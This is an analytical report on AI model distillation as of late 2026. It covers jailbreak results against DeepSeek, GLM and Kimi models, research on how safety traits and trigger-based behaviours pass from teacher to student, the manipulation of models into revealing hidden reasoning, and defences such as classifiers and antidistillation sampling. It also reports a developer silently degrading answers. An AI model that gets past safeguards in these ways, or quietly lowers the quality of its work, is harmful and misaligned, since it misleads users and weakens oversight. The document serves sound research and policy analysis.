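Several groups have tested models from the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later version of R1 that September. In July 2026, CAISI published an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with its British counterpart, a *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

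Some of the tests asked models to build exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.

| Source | Model | What the testers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | DeepSeek-R1 | 50 jailbreaks | all 50 worked |
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | 94% answered, compared with 8% for American models |
| *Security Stress Test* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | direct harmful requests | all refused |
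| *Security Stress Test* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | attacks that need little skill | 98 to 100% worked |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | most refused |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks | none refused |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | exploit-building and attacks on a simulated network | safeguards prevented neither |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals were thorough, but one public jailbreak written for the previous model still bypassed them without any changes. GLM-5.2 held up moderately well against public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it apparently refuses when a user admits to bad intentions and helps with the same kind of work when the user gives no explanation. Each of CAISI's 30 hacking requests stated a malicious purpose, while the exploit-building tasks did not. A stricter rule would also obstruct people who build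 exploits to test their own systems.

In 2026 CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and the Chinese models with no added filters, because a person who downloads a Chinese model would run it that way. This is the right comparison for judging which model would be easier to misuse, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the American and Chinese models comes from training.

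The 2025 tests raise the same issue. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights. DeepSeek's own website might have blocked more requests. But the American models tested included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published, so open release alone probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 94 percent against 8.

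The Chinese state research institute CAICT and the company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss it.

### Missing, worn down or removed

Like the tests in Anthropic's May paper, these results don't show that copying weakened the safeguards. In February Anthropic warned that distillation could spread dangerous capabilities "with many protections stripped out entirely". That wording is misleading, because in distillation the follower trains a different model that never had Claude's protections. It would better describe someone downloading a model and removing its refusals. Anthropic's more cautious claim, that copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, is better supported, because Claude's filters stay on Anthropic's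 servers and answers about coding rarely include refusals.

Distillation can also weaken a student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which students from several model families learned only from a teacher's answers to harmless requests. The students became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. A follower that copies Claude's coding answers could therefore unintentionally weaken its own safeguards, and would have to repair them afterwards.

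How much a follower invests in safety probably affects its models' safety more than copying does. In its September report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of copying Claude. Yet CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models it tested. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents. If copying determined how safe these models were, their results should have been more alike.

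A follower could try to copy refusals on purpose, but this may not work. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that jailbreaks worked more often on three small models after they were trained on a teacher's refusals. When the training data contained only simple refusals, the success rate fell by 1.7 and 6.7 percent for two of the models and rose by 7 percent for the third. All three became worse at arithmetic problems.

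In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a student model distilled from R1 became 25.3 percent safer after training on safety examples from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it too lost some reasoning ability. Companies that copy to catch up will be reluctant to accept such losses.

Even refusals that carry over may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares a small Llama model distilled from R1 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The Llama model's decision to refuse depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-20b moved towards a decision more gradually. This is possibly because the Llama model had learned to imitate deliberation without learning to use it to reach a decision.

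### What students inherit by accident

A student can also pick up traits that aren't mentioned in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted lists and trained a student on them. After this training, the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal when asked for its favorite.

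Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If *J* describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. In the simplest case, one training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

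step = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by Δ to see how far the two changes point the same way gives

Δ · step = η‖*J*Δ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's new trait and usually moves towards it, whatever the training data are about. The argument fails if the two models start with different weights, because the same change to the weights then has different effects in each. It therefore doesn't apply to extraction campaigns, since Kimi and Qwen did not start from Claude's weights.

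Results from later experiments conflict on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small set of additional weights, a common way to save computing, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student chose wolves up to 50 percent of the time with the introductory text used in training, but only about 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training.

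In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did find the effect when they trained every weight of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the control group did. Only 14 percent did so when the two had different architectures. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student through numbers.

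Ordinary answers are a more usual way to train a chatbot than number lists, and they seem to pass on more of the teacher model's traits. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made one version of a Qwen model more willing to accept harm to people and another more careful to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models from other families or generations on each version's correct answers. They tested the students in scenarios where an AI agent could meet its goal only by risking harm to someone.

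| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the careful teacher | Avoided harm after learning from the careless teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

A student can learn good behaviour from its teacher as well as bad. Students trained by the careful teacher avoided harm more often than before training, but they also became less willing to pursue their goals when only property was at risk. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and Granite hardly changed.

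Filtering the data would not easily prevent this. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2 percent of positions, often on everyday words such as "how". Excluding those positions from training cut the difference between the Granite students by 59 percent and between the Qwen students by 29 percent. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference.

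But the careful teacher did not consistently make students better at refusing harmful requests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. Its experiments used teachers trained to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Before distillation, the students refused 0.75 percent of requests with the trigger. Training on the teachers' ordinary written answers raised this to 1.1 percent, while training to match the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts raised it to 57.5 percent.

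Claude's refusals to help with biological weapons also appear only in response to rare requests. A rival using the API usually gets text without the full probabilities, so it probably copies few of those refusals when it collects answers about coding. Its model might still pick up some of Claude's general caution. These student models had seven or eight billion parameters and learned from teachers that researchers had deliberately made careful or careless, so Claude's answers could affect a model as large as Kimi K3 quite differently.

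Harmful habits can spread the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviour by student agents rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting after training on filtered data, though results varied widely between runs. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from reasoning teachers agreed with stereotypes more often than ordinary instruction-trained models did (10.5 percent against 4.9), but leaked much less private information in one test (49.7 percent against 96.5).

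A company that copies a model needs to test the student itself, because the teacher's safety record is an unreliable guide to the student's safety, even when the training data look harmless.

### Protecting weights that anyone can download

Since users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood.

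The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on a far larger model, which might infer some of the missing information from general biology.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data protects only the developer's own model. If Anthropic filtered Claude's training data, Moonshot could still train Kimi on unfiltered text. But Claude would know less about dangerous subjects, so filtering could limit what someone distills from it even after they get past its server-side filters.

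OpenAI took a different approach before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. It acted as a well-resourced attacker and trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the level the company classed as high risk. The private versions were slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what such models could do.

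This is a much better test of an open release than checking whether the published version refuses. But it doesn't make the model safer, and the result applies only to the attacks and tools available at the time. A model that passes could become more dangerous a year later, when people have better training methods.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei also said that "modular training strategies", the subject of recent work with AE Studio, a software and research company, might make open-weight models safer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier test of a modular approach. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that articles about biology changed only a designated part of the network, then deleted that part. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget.

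With this method, a developer could train one model, keep the complete version behind an API for vetted biologists, and publish a version without the part that holds dangerous knowledge. Data filtering would require training two models. But Shilov and colleagues used a very small model, and dangerous knowledge may be harder to separate from useful science in a frontier model.

### What a copy adds

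Whether weak safeguards matter depends partly on what people can already get. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open models should measure the models' marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They set out six steps: identify the threat, establish how serious it already is, examine existing defences, look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions.

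They applied this to research available in early 2024 and found too little evidence to judge most kinds of misuse. They thought open image models had clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people, but considered the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws.

The method is still useful, but the finding about hacking is out of date. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack once. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. Completing the attack is still far beyond anything an open-weight model could do in early 2024.

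How much K3 added depends on the comparison:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited to take full control, out of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was a moderate improvement over GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. It remained well behind the American models, but the testers had switched off those models' filters. An attacker whom the American companies would block might therefore gain more from K3 than the table suggests.

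Anyone who judges each model only against the latest rival will miss how much a series of small improvements can add up to within five months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites K3's failure to take full control as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was a reasonable reading of K3 in July, but by November K3.1 Pro was matching Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

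The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 gave more detailed answers to sensitive questions than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer might not help an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes better methods, including trials that compare people with and without access to a model, but says the methods for this kind of testing are still immature. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, is taking public comments on draft guidance for measuring such effects until February 2027, according to NIST.

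### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Wildeford and Bearman expect less safe Chinese models to loosen American companies' own standards, and some companies' written policies allow for it.

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

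That last promise is worth little when the other developer has published its weights, because any working filter is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. Kaplan told *Time*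 magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

Competition led Anthropic to loosen its rules in that case, but copying was at most part of the reason. Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, would have been advancing quickly even if no Chinese company had copied anything.

DeepSeek adopted its own policy on 3 December 2026, and it depends on rivals even more directly. For each of four dangers (cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), it compares a new model with those already available. ChinaTechNews describes three levels:

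| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | standard procedures |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | analysis against fixed red lines, protective measures, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | equal to leading closed models or better | approval, and evidence that the model stays safely below the red lines |

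A model can move down a level without becoming any safer. Suppose DeepSeek had finished a model in early July that was exactly as good at hacking as Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 was then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, so DeepSeek's model would have been at L2. Now that K3.1 Pro is available, the same model would be at L1 and would no longer need the committee's approval. Similarly, a stronger closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic could move a DeepSeek model from L3 to L2.

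The choice of tests also affects how capable a model appears. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so its experts will have some freedom in choosing a model's level.

DeepSeek's policy is still stricter than having no written rule. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested without server-side filters, and that DeepSeek says it will hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters, these tests are less demanding than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, because they don't cover what outsiders could do by retraining the model.

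The leaders' recent decisions do not show a general retreat from caution. Liu also reports that OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November to January to improve its protections. Both decisions concern models in development, so they don't show whether either company has relaxed the filters on models it already sells, although OpenAI's framework would require it to announce a change made because of a rival.

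## Whether copying can be stopped, and at what cost

A developer that sells a model's answers can't stop customers from learning something from them, but it can hide the material that teaches a student model most, close accounts that collect answers in bulk, or stop selling its best models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that fully restricting distillation seemed "almost impossible". In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Since February, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported large reductions in what copiers can extract, and Reuters has reported that the new defences helped delay a Chinese model.

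### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI show customers a summary of a model's reasoning trace, not the full text. Google also stopped showing Gemini's full traces, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Customers can still see roughly how the model reached its answer, but a developer trying to copy the model gets fewer of the steps to train on.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, includes an experiment on how much this matters. A model of the class of Astra, OpenAI's strongest line, worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the full traces and another on the summaries, then gave both a short run of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives their scores on two hacking benchmarks:

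| Benchmark and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, short reasoning only | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

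The students could use about 16,000 tokens in the short-reasoning row and about 520,000 in the others. The student trained on summaries did better under the shorter limit, perhaps because the other student had learned to reason at greater length than the limit allowed. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning made up for much of what the summaries left out, which fits Lambert's argument that most ability comes from that later training.

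*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar difference in programming. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. A follower limited to summaries loses those 8.6 points but keeps what its model learned from them.

### Keeping reasoning inside its conversation

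Hiding a model's reasoning works only if nobody can get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July campaign in which operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July alone, though many may have failed. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

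A model working as an agent needs its earlier reasoning during a long task, so the API can send that reasoning, encrypted, to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. But a model could also read this reasoning outside the conversation that had produced it, and the July campaign exploited this weakness.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The API ties the model's reasoning to the conversation before it, so if anyone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning. Classifiers check the user's input and the model's output, including anything the model sends to outside tools.

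Anthropic had made similar changes earlier in the autumn. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it introduced "preserved thinking", which restricts how API accounts created after 31 August can alter conversations that contain Claude's reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use Sonnet 5.5's reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

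OpenAI tested its defences using six AI models as attackers, which adapted to the target's replies. They extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

Suppose a follower wants 1,000 traces, the number that was enough to train s1. On average it would need

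1,000 / 0.54 ≈ 1,850 attempts

against the older model and

1,000 / 0.002 = 500,000 attempts

against the newer one. That many attempts would cost far more and be much easier to notice. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and human attackers may find methods that its six models did not. A single new method that works reliably could produce thousands of traces before OpenAI closes the gap.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. This figure comes from real traffic but covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects. The data that distillers still get could also be enough to be useful. On Lambert's assumption about tokens per exchange, 1 percent of what Alibaba collected between May and July would be at least 15 billion tokens, not much less than the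 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

### Finding coordinated accounts

A single request for a well-reasoned data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic wrote in its February post that the pattern becomes clear when variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for many repetitive requests about a few abilities that would be valuable for training. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often.

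Banning accounts is slow to produce lasting results because new ones replace them. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The number rose sharply over the summer, perhaps because OpenAI got better at finding campaigns, because there were more of them, or both. Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after an attack began. Closing accounts that quickly helps even if the copier returns, because each account yields less data.

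A company also sees only the traffic on its own service. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic wants other developers and cloud providers to adopt defences like its own, since copiers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. Switching may not set copiers back much. Lambert's experience with QwQ-32B suggests that training on an older open-weight model's outputs can sometimes work as well as training on a stronger model's, and nobody can ban users of an open-weight model.

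Commercial incentives discourage providers from cooperating. Distillers pay for what they use, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. A provider with weaker defences could gain that business.

### Answers that teach badly

A developer could also leave its model's answers visible but make them less useful for training. "Antidistillation Sampling", a 2025 paper by Savani, Trockman and colleagues, describes a way to do this. The method uses a small stand-in for the follower's student model to work out which tokens would make the stand-in worse at some task if it trained on them. The teacher then chooses those tokens more often.

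Let θ be the stand-in's weights and *g* the direction in which changing them increases its errors fastest. For each possible token, the method calculates

Δ = [log *p*(token; θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(token; θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. If Δ is positive, the damaged version of the stand-in finds the token more likely than the original version does. Training on that token would therefore move the student towards the damaged version. The teacher then chooses tokens in proportion to

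exp(log *p*(token; teacher) / τ + λΔ)

where τ is the ordinary sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher would write "so" 60 percent of the time and "thus" 40 percent, with Δ at −0.5 and +0.5. With τ and λ both set to 1, the probabilities become about 36 and 64 percent. A reader would hardly care which word appeared, but over thousands of tokens these choices can make a trace teach badly.

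In small experiments on mathematics problems, students learned less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher's accuracy was similar. Making the effect stronger also made the teacher's answers less accurate. The method also depends on the stand-in resembling the real student, but a developer doesn't know exactly what model a rival is training or what else the rival will do with the data.

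In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. They also warned that the Chinese companies check the quality of the responses they collect to detect such countermeasures. An altered answer therefore has to spoil the training without being so bad that the company collecting it discards it.

Honest customers would suffer if a developer wrongly suspected them of copying. A programmer whose request is refused knows to complain or try another service, but one who gets slightly worse code may never find out. An independent tester given worse answers could publish misleading results about the model.

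Anthropic announced a related hidden restriction when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make the model less effective for some work on developing competing AI models without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Its measures against distillation would remain visible, though. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such a silent intervention.

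### Fewer customers for the strongest models

A company can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by not letting them use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which kept the model's answers from almost everyone who might have trained on them. Built In expects the campaign against distillation to encourage more limited releases.

Lambert considered a milder version in February, in which a company offers its best model only inside its own products. He thought no leading developer would risk giving up its API soon, because the API is so basic to the business. Even if one did, followers could still try to collect answers from its products. Restricting a model to vetted customers protects it better but loses even more sales, so it suits a short period before release better than the model's whole life.

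Blocking distillation doesn't prevent other kinds of theft. In her Senate testimony, Toner described an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Hackers also took four terabytes of data from the training-data supplier Mercor. Stolen weights would be much more useful than any collection of answers, because the thief would have the whole model. Toner worries that concentrating on distillation could divert effort from these threats.

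### The law in December 2026

American policy on distillation consists of companies' terms of use, statements by the executive branch, and proposals in Congress, and the strongest binding measure concerns chips.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revised Usage Policies | forbid using its models to help build substitutes for them | in force since 20 November 2026 |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | commits the government to work with AI companies against foreign distillation | issued on 23 April |
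| House bill 8283 | would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions | approved by a House committee on 22 April |
| Sanctions or Entity List action over distillation | would restrict business with the companies accused | threatened in July, with no Entity List action by mid-October |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | requires licences aimed at Chinese use of advanced American chips abroad | in force since 19 November |

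OpenAI's policies forbid training a competing model on its models' answers. They also forbid using its models to create training tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data for a competing model. The ban applies even to someone who does this work for another company and trains nothing. The policies also ban attempts to extract hidden reasoning and require companies that resell direct access to the models to get OpenAI's approval.

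Violating these terms is a breach of contract. OpenAI can close the account, but enforcing the contract against a company in China would be much harder. Toner notes that using distillation to re-create a competitor's training data might also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. If courts agreed, developers would have a stronger legal claim.

The White House sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). In it, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to help American companies identify it, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that the memorandum still needs specific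 accountability mechanisms and further policy on the link between distillation and access to chips. Under a June memorandum on military AI, officials must work with "willing private-sector companies" to protect their models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

House bill 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Whoever does this must also get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer a person's purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or the timing of a rival model's development.

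This definition lets each company decide much of what counts as an attack, because training that complies with the company's terms is exempt. The bill covers only closed models, so it would not apply to training on the output of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which the security agencies listed among Moonshot's sources. American copiers would not face its sanctions, since the bill covers only foreign entities, though not just Chinese ones. A foreign university could be covered if it trained a research model on a closed American model's answers in breach of the owner's terms.

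Under the bill, the State Department would have 180 days to identify offenders, and the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress within 210 days. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says offenders could have their assets blocked by sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. On 20 November, OpenAI was still calling for legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign companies for such copying, so the bill does not seem to have become law by then.

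The government can act under existing law, and Just Security recommends doing so in stages, with penalties that grow if the campaigns continue. But in mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List in response to the distillation allegations. Z.ai had already been on the list since January 2025, over alleged help to China's military, and has released several strong models since, so being listed evidently isn't enough on its own to stop a company from catching up.

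The November rule targets Chinese companies that use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. It does not prohibit distillation, but a company with less computing power will have more trouble training on the answers it collects.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

On 26 November, Reuters reported that American safeguards and chip restrictions were slowing two Chinese developers. Its story, carried as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), is the nearest thing so far to a natural experiment on what happens when copying becomes harder. It covers several claims, with different causes and different amounts of support:

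| Claim | Cause given | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so | none | two anonymous people |
| GLM-5.5 was late | partly, better safeguards against distillation | one of those people |
| GLM-5.5 could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | limits on computing power | the same person |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | complete loss of overseas computing power | anonymous people |

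Only one of these claims is about distillation, and the delay it explains was short when Reuters published the story, since November had not ended. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards might account for part of a delay of about a month. A month would matter to a company that is only a few months behind, but it is small compared with the years copying would have to save if Chinese progress depended on it.

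Judging by their timing, Anthropic's defences could plausibly have contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Anthropic introduced its main changes between late August and mid-October, when Z.ai could have been collecting data for the model. OpenAI introduced its strongest defences with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, too late to explain much of a delay to a model due that month. The Commerce rule took effect two days after Astra's release, so it probably explains little of the original delay either, unless data-centre operators had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance.

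The delay could have other causes. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. A developer's first attempt at a much larger model can run late for many reasons. Z.ai also says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the company had less reason to hurry.

Anonymous sources may know the facts but have reasons to slant them. Someone close to Z.ai might prefer to blame American safeguards rather than the company's own mistakes, or might exaggerate the damage to argue against the chip rule. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic gave the sources' account some independent support in its September report, where it said Zhipu had already given up on Fable when safeguards spoiled the results. But Anthropic wants its defences to look effective.

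The forecast about Moonshot concerns computing power and assumes the company loses all access to it, which had not happened. Moonshot's progress would not necessarily halve if it released models half as often, because each might be a larger improvement on the last. Still, the expected effect of losing chips is much larger than the one delay attributed to safeguards.

In February, Lambert doubted that anyone could fully restrict distillation, and thought restricting chip sales would have far more effect. Both points hold up fairly well and are consistent with the Reuters story. Judging by Anthropic's results, however, partial restriction seems to work better than his phrase "almost impossible" might imply. Brockman's optimism also has some support, although making copying slower and more expensive does not solve the problem.

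Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, so Moonshot could have collected most of the model's training data before the new defences. A better test would compare models that Chinese developers train mostly on data collected after October 2026. If the defences matter, developers that relied heavily on Claude should fall further behind than those that did not, even after allowing for differences in computing power.

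### Costs to customers and researchers

The new defences make some products worse. Agent developers often shorten long conversations by summarising old messages or trimming the results of earlier steps. With OpenAI's newer models, such changes cause the API to discard later reasoning. The model then has to work the problem out again, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI offers its own way to shorten conversations without this problem, but developers have to rebuild their software to use it.

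Anthropic's classifier blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests by mistake. Because extraction attempts are rare, even an error rate this low can mean that many blocked requests are innocent. If a share *b* of all requests are extraction attempts, the classifier catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, then

innocent share of blocked requests = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *bd*]

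Suppose *f* is 0.1 percent and *d* is 99 percent. If one request in 100 is an extraction attempt, about 9 percent of the blocked requests are innocent. If one in 1,000 is an attempt, about half of the blocked requests are innocent. These attempt rates are invented, but they show why billing for blocked requests is unfair to some customers. Anthropic acknowledges the problem. OpenAI's November report gives no figure for wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞.

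Hidden reasoning can also make agents less safe to use. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them in order to notice when an agent stops following orders. He admits that reasoning traces aren't always reliable, but says they are often the first sign of trouble. A summary may leave that sign out. The developer can still monitor the full trace, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

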